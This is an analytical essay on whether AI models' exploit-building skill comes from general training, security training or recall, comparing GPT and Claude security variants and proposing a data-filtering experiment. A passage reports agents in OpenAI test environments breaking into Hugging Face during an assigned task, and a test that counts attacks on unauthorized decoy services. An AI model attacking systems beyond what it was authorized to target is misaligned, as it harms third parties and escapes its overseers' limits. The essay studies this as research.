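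The two ExploitGym rows are not comparable either, because in August OpenAI moved to its own new version of the test, with tighter isolation and monitoring. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored 32.1%, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), compared with GPT-5.5-Cyber's 39.5% in June. Yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber does better than the older model when both are tested on the new version. The new version is therefore evidently harder or has stricter criteria for success.

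Ranking companies by these numbers is also a mistake. GPT-5.5's 25.95% is 233 flaws, far more than Mythos Preview's 157, but Mythos Preview's figure leaves out break-ins through other flaws. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether GPT-5.5's figure does too.

The choice of general model makes a large difference. GPT-6 Astra's reported 42.4% is 10 percentage points above the score of GPT-5.6-Cyber, the security version of its predecessor. If both models took the same version of the test, waiting for the next general model raised the score more than specializing the current one. That would be strong evidence for transfer if Astra's training had contained no security tasks.

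### Skill, effort and willingness

A security-trained version of a general model can score higher without being more skilled, because it refuses fewer tasks. Suppose the general model refuses 20% of the tasks in a test and solves 40% of the rest, for a score of 32%. An equally skilled version that never refuses would score 40%.

GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses far fewer requests for advanced security work than GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model it is built on. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of how often models respond to such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them and Sol completed 1.5%. Removing the external filters that screen requests to Sol raised its figure only to 2.0%, so nearly all of its refusals came from the model itself.

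Sol did well on the older flaws in ExploitBench, so it does not refuse everything. Whether a model refuses depends a lot on the request's wording and apparent purpose. No one can work out how much of a gain refusals explain unless OpenAI publishes the number of refusals in each benchmark.

OpenAI may already have the model needed to separate the effect of greater willingness from that of greater skill. Before the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, it released a preview designed mainly to refuse less, and it later added training to improve the model's skill. The preview's ExploitGym score would show roughly how much of the 13.6-point gain came from each. If the preview scored 35%, for instance, about 9 points would be due to willingness and 4.5 to skill. OpenAI's announcement compares the full version only with GPT-5.5.

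The comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber is more informative, because refusals can't explain all of it. OpenAI reports that the security version did better at two things:

- building exploits for the known flaws in ExploitGym
- finding new flaws in current open-source projects, where the score also depends on how serious the flaws are and how accurately the model rates them

But it did worse than Sol on another internal test of finding flaws and reporting them. OpenAI thinks this is because the model's reports are sometimes shorter and less detailed. It also did worse on ExploitBench with the standard limit of 300 turns, though doubling the limit narrowed the gap.

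Extra security training did not improve performance on every security test. The ExploitBench result is notable because ExploitGym also tests whether a model can build an exploit for a known flaw. OpenAI says Sol uses fewer tokens on ExploitBench, and that GPT-5.6-Cyber generally reasons at greater length. A model that has learned to be thorough may run out of turns. Greater effort could also explain some of GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage where it did better, and a user might get that effort from Sol by asking it to keep going.

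OpenAI described the improvement as affecting "some specialized cyber tasks that we directly trained for" and concluded that it was too small to move the model from "High" to "Critical" in its safety framework. This suggests that security training helps most on tasks similar to those in the training, as it did for the small classifiers.

OpenAI also lists discoveries by GPT-5.6-Cyber, including two previously unknown flaws in V8 that an attacker could combine and at least five flaws in a popular mobile operating system. Google has fixed one of the V8 flaws and rated it high severity. These discoveries can't show what the extra training added unless someone runs the same search with Sol on the same budget.

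### GPT-6 Cyber, Linux and Firefox

OpenAI released the security version of GPT-6 Astra on November 5, 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that researchers set.

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system in which groups of agents search for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. The agents also confirm the flaws, test whether they are exploitable and write patches. One run confirmed 948 flaws that would let someone with limited access to a computer take full control of it, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. According to Bot Mutiny, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in all and built working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol built 166 with the same harness.

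Sol and GPT-6 Cyber used the same harness, so the harness doesn't explain the difference in their results. But Sol is the previous general model, so the 948 exploits reflect both the step from Sol to Astra and the step from Astra to GPT-6 Cyber. Running Astra in the same harness would separate the two effects.

Other tests give very different estimates of how large the first step, from Sol to Astra, might be. On FrontierCyber, Irregular found that Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol. At that ratio, Astra would have built about 420 exploits on Linux, and the security version's 948 would be slightly more than double that. On OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, the ratio was ten to one, which would have put Astra alone above 948. The security training could therefore account for more than half of the security version's Linux exploits, or almost none.

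OpenAI's August announcement offers a possible clue, crediting GPT-5.6-Cyber with finding more than 400 flaws of this kind in "a popular operating system kernel". If that kernel was Linux, the security version of the older model found more than twice Sol's 166 with no change in the underlying general model. But a flaw that could give an attacker more access is not the same as a working exploit, and the two searches may have differed in size and method.

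GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox that Mozilla, the browser's maker, rated as high severity. It also showed that 30 known problems were more serious than people had thought. Because Mozilla rated the flaws, this is stronger evidence of real-world skill than a score OpenAI calculates itself. Riley (2026) writes in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* that Mozilla has released fixes for many of the flaws. Neither article gives a result for Astra on the same search, so the Firefox findings don't show what effect the extra training had.

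### Staying inside the agreed limits

The extra training was also meant to limit which targets the model attacks. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only targets that a researcher has authorized.

To test this, OpenAI gave the model a difficult task and surrounded it with other services it had deliberately made easy to break into. Attacking any of them counted as a violation. Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber committed violations in 0.07% of runs without safety instructions, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations.

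As with the Linux run, the models being compared were built on different general models, so Astra may account for some of the improvement. This kind of training also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. If a test gives credit for any route to the goal, a model that has learned to ignore tempting shortcuts may score lower than one that hasn't. A small gain in score over Astra could therefore understate the gain in skill.

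### An outside comparison

OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber does better than Astra on most security tasks. Irregular tested both models and, according to Riley, found them broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber was stronger on long, multi-step tasks. Neither model got past fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own challenges, and OpenAI rates both models "Critical".

These findings are compatible. A 6-point gain on ExploitGym is detectable with hundreds of tasks but could easily go undetected in a smaller test. Irregular's tests are also less likely to resemble OpenAI's training tasks. If security training mainly improves the specific skills a developer trains for, outside testers should measure smaller gains than the developer does.

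The extra training appears to have helped with long tasks, an exception that is harder to fit with a simple division between general and security skills. Planning and recovery resemble ordinary computer work, so Astra's gains on long operations had seemed to be evidence of transfer. Practising long attacks may improve planning and persistence as well as knowledge of flaws, or small gains at each step may compound. In either case, success on a long operation is weak evidence that a model learned to plan from general work alone.

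### The security training that both models share

Comparing a general model with its security version has an important advantage over comparing old and new flaws, because subtracting one score from the other should remove most of the effect of recall from pretraining. Both models start from the same pretraining, which included the same write-ups, patches and vulnerability reports, so recall from it should help both about equally. If the security training included the test flaws themselves, recall from that training would not cancel out.

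But subtracting Astra's score from GPT-6 Cyber's gives only the effect of the additional training, because security training that both models share also cancels out. Suppose that general training alone would have brought Astra to 10% on ExploitGym, and that security tasks in its own training raised this to 42%. GPT-6 Cyber's extra training then adds 6 points. The difference between the scores is only those 6 points, although security training is responsible for 38 of GPT-6 Cyber's 48. If general training alone had brought Astra to 40%, both models' scores would be the same, but security training would be responsible for only 8 points.

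This is a realistic concern because OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that it had directly trained GPT-5.3-Codex, which it sold for general programming, for security. OpenAI could easily have reused those training tasks for the later GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and a company has little reason to discard tasks that worked. OpenAI has not said whether it reused them.

In its August announcement, OpenAI attributed GPT-5.6-Cyber's advantage in finding new flaws to specialized training, so Sol presumably had less practice at that task, or none. Sol could still have been trained extensively on other security tasks, such as identifying known flaws or repairing them.

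If a general model has already had a lot of security training, more of it will probably help less, since the easiest improvements come first. A small gap between a general model and its security version could therefore mean that programming and reasoning skills transfer so well that the model hardly needs security training, or that it has already had most of that training. In the second case, the small gap would not be evidence of transfer, because the "general" model would already be a security model.

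*Cyber-Zero* and *VulnLLM-R* only partly avoid this problem. Their base models are open and the researchers describe the added data in detail, but the companies that made the Qwen models chose the earlier training, and the pretraining almost certainly included security text. These experiments have the best-documented training, but their models are much less capable than Astra and far from the frontier. The frontier models come in pairs whose shared training is mostly secret.

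## Training with security text removed, and the design of a decisive test

Researchers can test what security text contributes by removing it before pretraining. Comparing a general model with its security version can't show this, because both have usually been trained on the same security text. If a model trained without text about vulnerabilities can still find and exploit them, its skill must have come from other material. If it can't, but programs as well as a model trained with that text, the text was necessary. This is the most direct evidence available, because researchers change one source of the skill and measure the effect instead of inferring the source from a model's answers.

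Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes security text from a model's training data and then tests the model's practical security skill. The nearest evidence comes from medicine and biology, where researchers have trained models from scratch on filtered data, and from commercial models that Anthropic says it kept away from security tasks.

### Filtering out medicine and biology

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping biology. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous skills because they lacked the resources to train models large enough to show such skills. They used a small classifier to label the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, as medical or not, then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. In the strictest version,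 a blank marker replaced every medical token. In another, the medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model wasn't trained to predict them. For comparison, they also trained models on data with whole medical documents removed.

The researchers measured the effect of filtering by estimating how much computing power an unfiltered model would need to predict medical articles as well as a filtered one. To match the largest model trained with medical tokens removed, an unfiltered model would need less than 1/7,000 of the computing power used to train that model. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew with model size under both methods.

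Rathi and Radford also gave the largest models exam questions, to test whether they could use medical knowledge as well as predict articles. The filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exams. Filtering did not noticeably lower their scores in biology, other sciences or the humanities. Training on the rest of the corpus therefore gave the models almost none of the medical skill that these exams measure.

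Filtering may have a smaller effect on security than on medicine. Medical exams mostly test facts, such as which drug treats a disease, that nobody can work out by reasoning alone, so medicine probably shows close to the largest effect that filtering can have. In the name-badge program, by contrast, the need for a length check can be deduced from how storage works.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the pretraining data of larger models, with 6.9 billion parameters. The stronger filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.42% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions about the removed subject and showed no loss elsewhere. They still did poorly after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, which is good evidence that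 the knowledge was absent and not just hidden. But the models could still use such information when it appeared in the prompt, so a filtered model has to be tested without manuals or web access.

A weaker filter can leave most of a skill in place. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, filtering harmful text out of the training data lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. This does not show transfer, because the model could have learned what remained from harmful text that the filter missed.

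EleutherAI, the research group that led *Deep Ignorance*, wrote that none of the companies that filter their training data for safety had described their methods, how much text they removed, or what measured effect this had on the model.

### The closest experiments on security

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters with and without research papers on security, networking and operating systems. For the 800-million-parameter model, these papers made up about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the training data. They kept ordinary web pages and code, including any security content, so a "filtered" model could still have been trained on vulnerability reports and write-ups of security competitions.

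The researchers measured only how well each model predicted text. They expressed this as a compute ratio, the fraction of its training that an unfiltered model needs to predict the text as well as the filtered model. A ratio of 1 means filtering did not worsen prediction. Larger models had lower ratios on the removed subjects combined (security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp).

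Roland and colleagues speculate that a small model is still learning how language works in general, which it can learn from any text. They suggest that a larger model has already mastered the basics, so more of its improvement on security papers comes from learning about security, which other text can't supply. If this is right, tests on small models will exaggerate transfer. But predicting a security paper depends heavily on knowing its vocabulary, while finding a flaw may depend more on following what a program does. The result doesn't show how well the filtered models would have found flaws.

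In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) also worked on security, but their method keeps the knowledge in the model. During additional training, they put a special marker in front of hazardous sentences. They then taught the model to refuse hazardous questions unless the marker was present. A company would never show the marker to the public.

Most of their experiments concern biology. For security, they applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and marked 34.9% of the sentences in the hazardous material. Across the range of hazardous-question scores the method covered, the model kept more of its harmless skills than under any alternative. The result, which they present only as a graph, shows that a model can selectively withhold hazardous security knowledge, but it doesn't show how the model would perform without that knowledge.

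Their preparations are more informative about removing security text. They had to add 4,173 harmless security documents because harmless and hazardous knowledge are closer together in security than in biology, and the model would otherwise have refused too much. Their list of terms for identifying hazardous security text includes the names of common functions for printing text and allocating memory, so a filter that removed every page containing those terms would also remove a lot of ordinary programming text.

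### Claude Opus 4.7 and its successors

Anthropic tried to separate the two skills in a commercial model. When it released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's security capabilities during training, but did not say how. It also described the model as a notable improvement on Opus 4.6 in advanced software engineering.

On CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, gentic.news gives Opus 4.7 a score of 73.1%, against a revised 73.8% for Opus 4.6. A higher score was possible, since Mythos Preview had scored 83%. Programming improved while this security score stayed flat, which suggests that developers can separate the skills to some extent. The article calls the flat score a policy choice, but that is an inference, because nobody outside Anthropic knows what Opus 4.7 would have scored without the intervention.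 An earlier system card had also given Opus 4.6 a score of 67%, so the revision moved its score by about 7 points, while the two models differ by only 0.7.

Anthropic took a simpler approach with its next models. It wrote in its announcement of Claude Opus 5, which Willison quotes, that it "intentionally avoided training Opus 5 on cyber tasks" and had done the same with Opus 4.8. This claim is stronger than the one about Mythos Preview because it covers the tasks themselves, not just the purpose of the training. Anthropic also wrote that the skills of the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 probably came from its general abilities rather than targeted training.

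The table gives results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5. ExploitBench counts complete exploits in 410 attempts, and the Firefox test counts them in 250.

| Model | ExploitBench | Firefox | Targets in open-source projects with any success | CyScenarioBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | | | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 22 | 38.5% | 24.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 131 | 79.4% | 33.7% |
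| Claude Mythos 5 | 132 | 221 | 80% | 47.0% |

Even Opus 4.8 was well ahead of Opus 4.6, which had built only two Firefox exploits. Anthropic reports that the largest general gains from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 were in programming, computer use and long projects, and security performance improved as well. If Anthropic's description of the training is complete, a model can get much better at building exploits without practicing security tasks.

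That is the best evidence so far that general improvement raises security skill in leading models, but it does not show transfer. Opus 5's pretraining data presumably included a great deal about security. All 41 flaws in ExploitBench had public patches by the model's knowledge cutoff of May 2026, so it may have memorized some of the flaws. Security bugs among its programming tasks could also have contributed to its skill, as with Mythos Preview.

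The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. They are nearly equal at finding flaws, but Mythos 5 is much better at exploiting them, as we would expect if exploitation needs special practice. However, Anthropic doesn't say in the system card whether it gave Mythos 5 such practice, and the models differ in other ways. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the gap only partly to the training Anthropic avoided, and notes that Opus 5 costs half as much as Fable 5, the general-access version of Mythos 5.

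The gap almost disappeared on whole networks. AISI found that an early version of Opus 5 completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts, about as well as the Mythos models. On a newer range with some basic defenses, it got one step further than any earlier model, although the Mythos models completed more steps on average. These results fit the view that general training helps most with planning and recovering from errors.

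### Refusals, effort and lost ability

A model can score lower on security tasks because it refuses them, stops too early, or can no longer do them. Only the last is evidence about what training or filtering removed. Lee and colleagues found in biology that similar scores can have very different causes. They asked Qwen2.5-14B open-ended questions after applying their own method, and again after applying RMU, which edits a finished model to remove its knowledge of a subject.

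| Version of the model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.7% | 0.5% | 56.7% |
| With the marker method | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.8% |
| With RMU | 8.4% | 0.4% | 91.2% |

The first column alone doesn't show that either method removed the knowledge. With the marker method, nearly all of the loss came from the model refusing to answer. In a multiple-choice version, supplying the marker brought accuracy back to 80.4%, slightly above the original 79.2%. RMU produced wrong answers instead, but these don't prove that the knowledge was gone, because when Roland and colleagues used a similar method of forgetting, a little retraining reversed most of its effect.

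A test should check separately whether a model scored poorly because it made little effort. Anthropic ran ExploitBench once with the model free to stop at any time and once with the harness prompting it to continue. Opus 5 demonstrated an average of 9.62 of the 16 capabilities in the first version and 10.14 in the second, so giving up early explains little of its shortfall. Anthropic also switched off the external safeguards for these tests, but a model can still refuse on its own, as OpenAI found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

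For Opus 4.7, the flat CyberGym score could reflect any of the three causes. To tell them apart, Anthropic could publish the number of refusals, repeat the test while prompting the model to continue, and briefly retrain the model on a few solved security tasks. If retraining raised the score quickly, the model probably already had the ability. If the score rose slowly, as with O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, Anthropic had probably prevented the model from learning it.

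### Six models that would separate the sources

Opus 5 suggests what happens without deliberate security practice, and the filtering studies suggest what happens without text on a subject. A decisive test would vary both. It needs three pretraining corpora:

- the full corpus
- the corpus without security text
- the corpus without an equal amount of randomly chosen text

Removing text also leaves a model with less to learn from, and the random cut measures that effect alone. Ideally, the randomly removed text would come from the same kinds of source as the security text, such as forums, code and research papers, because losing a technical discussion may hurt a model more than losing a celebrity news story.

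Researchers would make two copies of each pretrained model and train both with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. One copy would also practise security tasks, while the other would do an equal amount of extra programming. This would produce six models from only three pretraining runs. None of the ordinary programming tasks should contain a security bug.

All six models would take the same tests, without internet access. The tests would cover old public flaws, the same flaws in rewritten code, new flaws published after researchers had collected the training data, and flaws in private programs. The researchers would count refusals separately and prompt models that stopped early to continue. They would also test ordinary programming, because a lower security score would be hard to interpret if the model trained without security text had also become worse at programming.

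The next table shows the results we would expect from models without security practice if their skill had a single source. All the numbers are invented. The first number in each cell is the success rate of the model trained with random text removed, and the second is the success rate of the model trained with security text removed.

| Main source of the skill | Old flaws | Old flaws, rewritten | New flaws | Private programs |
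|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item recall | 60% → 20% | 35% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 20% → 20% |
| Security knowledge, including pattern recall | 60% → 20% | 58% → 20% | 55% → 18% | 50% → 17% |
| Transfer | 60% → 58% | 58% → 56% | 55% → 53% | 50% → 48% |

If a model does well on security tasks because it recalls specific flaws, removing security text from its training should lower its performance only on flaws it could have read about. If it relies on general security knowledge, performance should fall on all flaws. If its ability transfers from general training, removing the text should make little difference.

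A real model would probably use all three. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model trained without random text solves 60% of the old flaws and 50% of the new ones, while the model trained without security text solves 38% of each. Neither model can recall answers to the new flaws, so the 12-point difference there estimates the contribution of security knowledge. The difference on the old flaws is 22 points, and the extra 10 points estimate item recall. The 38% that the model solves without any security text would count as transfer.

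If a single model scores higher on old flaws than on new ones, the cause could be recall of the old flaws or the greater difficulty of the new ones. The model trained without security text separates these explanations because its training text covered neither set, so the gap between its scores shows the difference in difficulty. In this example, that gap is zero.

The subtraction assumes that the sources' effects add up, which may not be true of exploits. A model might know enough to complete 19 of 20 steps but score nothing because it lacks one fact. Partial credit, as in ExploitBench, would help. The test also needs many flaws. With 400 old and 400 new ones, the margin of error on the 10 points of item recall would be almost 10 points, and with 1,000 of each it would be about 6. Researchers should also repeat each pretraining run, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

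Here are invented results on the new flaws for all six models:

| Pretraining corpus | Extra programming practice | Security practice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 51% | 71% | 20 points |
| Random text removed | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Security text removed | 38% | 66% | 28 points |

With security practice, removing the security text lowers the score by 4 points instead of 12. A model that had never read about security would have learned most of what it needed through practice. If practice instead raised the last model only from 38% to 42%, the benefit of practice would depend heavily on earlier reading. In the dispute about Mythos Preview, a gain of 2 or 3 points from practice would favor Anthropic's view that general improvement is enough, while a jump from near zero to 70% would favor Millidge's view that practice made the difference.

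The filter removes both reports on individual flaws and general security advice, so this design can't separate recall of known flaw patterns from general security knowledge. A fourth corpus could keep the security textbooks and remove only the reports.

### What counts as security text?

*On excluding dangerous information from training*, an online essay, proposes removing every CVE entry, along with text on types of vulnerability, attack methods, defenses, and security tools. That covers the obvious cases, but a programming course that tells students to check the length of a name before copying it teaches security, even if it never uses the word. Many bug fixes also close security holes without mentioning them.

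If the filter keeps this material, some of the apparent transfer will be security knowledge. If it removes the material, the model may lose ordinary programming skill, which would make transfer look too small. Roland and colleagues warn that a clean separation may be impossible when subjects overlap this much. O'Brien, joint lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, writes in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that he would like to explore whether offensive security knowledge can be removed without harming ordinary software skills.

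Researchers can at least measure how much the boundary matters by training one model with a narrow filter and another with a broad one. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) does this for biology, using a weak filter that removes only biology articles and a strict one that also removes articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. For security, the narrow filter might remove reports and attack write-ups, and the broad one might also remove bug fixes and advice about safe programming. If both filtered models did equally well on new flaws, the boundary would hardly matter. If they differed a lot, the test would give a range for transfer instead of a single number.

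### Missed text

Even with a clear definition of security text, a filter will miss some of it. Suryanto and colleagues flagged roughly 90 billion security tokens in FineWeb. A filter that caught 99% of them would leave about 900 million, more than 20 times the size of the security collection in Roland and colleagues' experiment with an 800-million-parameter model. Small remnants can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on English documents, picked up basic French from occasional phrases in those documents.

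Missing labels cause the same problem. When Roland and colleagues labeled only half of their data, the filtered model's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85, so filtering had done little. Their method, which gives each subject a small removable part of the network, did better, with a ratio of 0.60. The researchers think that once this part has specialized, it also absorbs much of what the model learns from unlabeled text on the subject.

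One remedy is to make the filter more aggressive, though this would also remove some harmless text. Another is to train several models with different amounts of security text removed, such as 50%, 90% and 99%. If the score on new flaws levels off well before the last step, the security text that the filter missed probably matters little. If the score is still falling, some of the remaining skill comes from that text. The corpus should also exclude material written by other language models, which could pass on security knowledge without appearing to be about security.

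### From small models to large ones

Researchers can afford to pretrain small models several times, but small models may be unable to do the tasks. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters did too poorly on medical exam questions to show whether filtering had worked, and writing exploits is much harder than answering those questions. The 7-billion-parameter general model in *Cyber-Zero* solved enough capture-the-flag challenges to leave some room to measure a drop, but a model of that size would probably score close to zero on ExploitBench whether or not its training data included security text.

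It is also unclear whether removing security text would affect larger models more or less than smaller ones. Roland and colleagues' trend suggests that larger models depend more on text about the subject. But larger models are also better at reasoning about unfamiliar programs, which could make them depend on it less. The best approach is to run the test at several model sizes, starting with simple tasks such as telling a flawed function from its patched version.

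Only an AI company could run the full test near the frontier. Roland and colleagues' method could reduce the training it requires, because a single run produces a model whose security part can be switched on or off. The method has closely matched ordinary filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, but it is an approximation because security text still sometimes updates the shared part of the network.

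### Searching the training data

Some developers publish their training data, which allows a cheaper test of recall. For each flaw in a benchmark, researchers can search the data for its CVE number, its patch and paraphrased descriptions of it. They can then compare the model's success on flaws that appear often, rarely or never.

Widely discussed flaws may also be easier, or occur in better-known software. A fairer comparison would use pairs of similar flaws from the same project and year, where the web crawler happened to collect the report on only one. The search can also test for pattern recall by counting how many examples of each CWE type the data contains. If a model does as well on rare types as on common ones of similar difficulty, it probably relies less on published patterns.

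The search can't show what a model learned from a document, and it may miss a paraphrase. It also works only for models whose training data is public, and these models are usually weaker than the leading ones. O'Brien and colleagues have released their models and data, but did not train the models to compete with the best of their size.

### Testing a model at each stage

A developer could also run the snapshot test suggested for Mythos Preview, comparing versions of a model saved after each stage of training. This would show the effect of reinforcement learning without a new pretraining run.

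A freshly pretrained model may fail because it doesn't know how to use the harness. The developer should first give every version a short course in the harness's commands, using examples unrelated to security, and then allow many attempts. Suppose the pretrained model builds an exploit in 0.5% of its attempts. A single attempt would almost always fail, but in 200 attempts it would succeed at least once about 63% of the time (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). In that case, later training would have made an existing skill more reliable instead of creating it.

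Suppose practice on ordinary programming then raised the success rate on new flaws from 0.5% to 30%. The practice might have taught the model to reason about unfamiliar programs, or helped it use security text from its pretraining. Repeating the comparison on a model pretrained without that text would show which.
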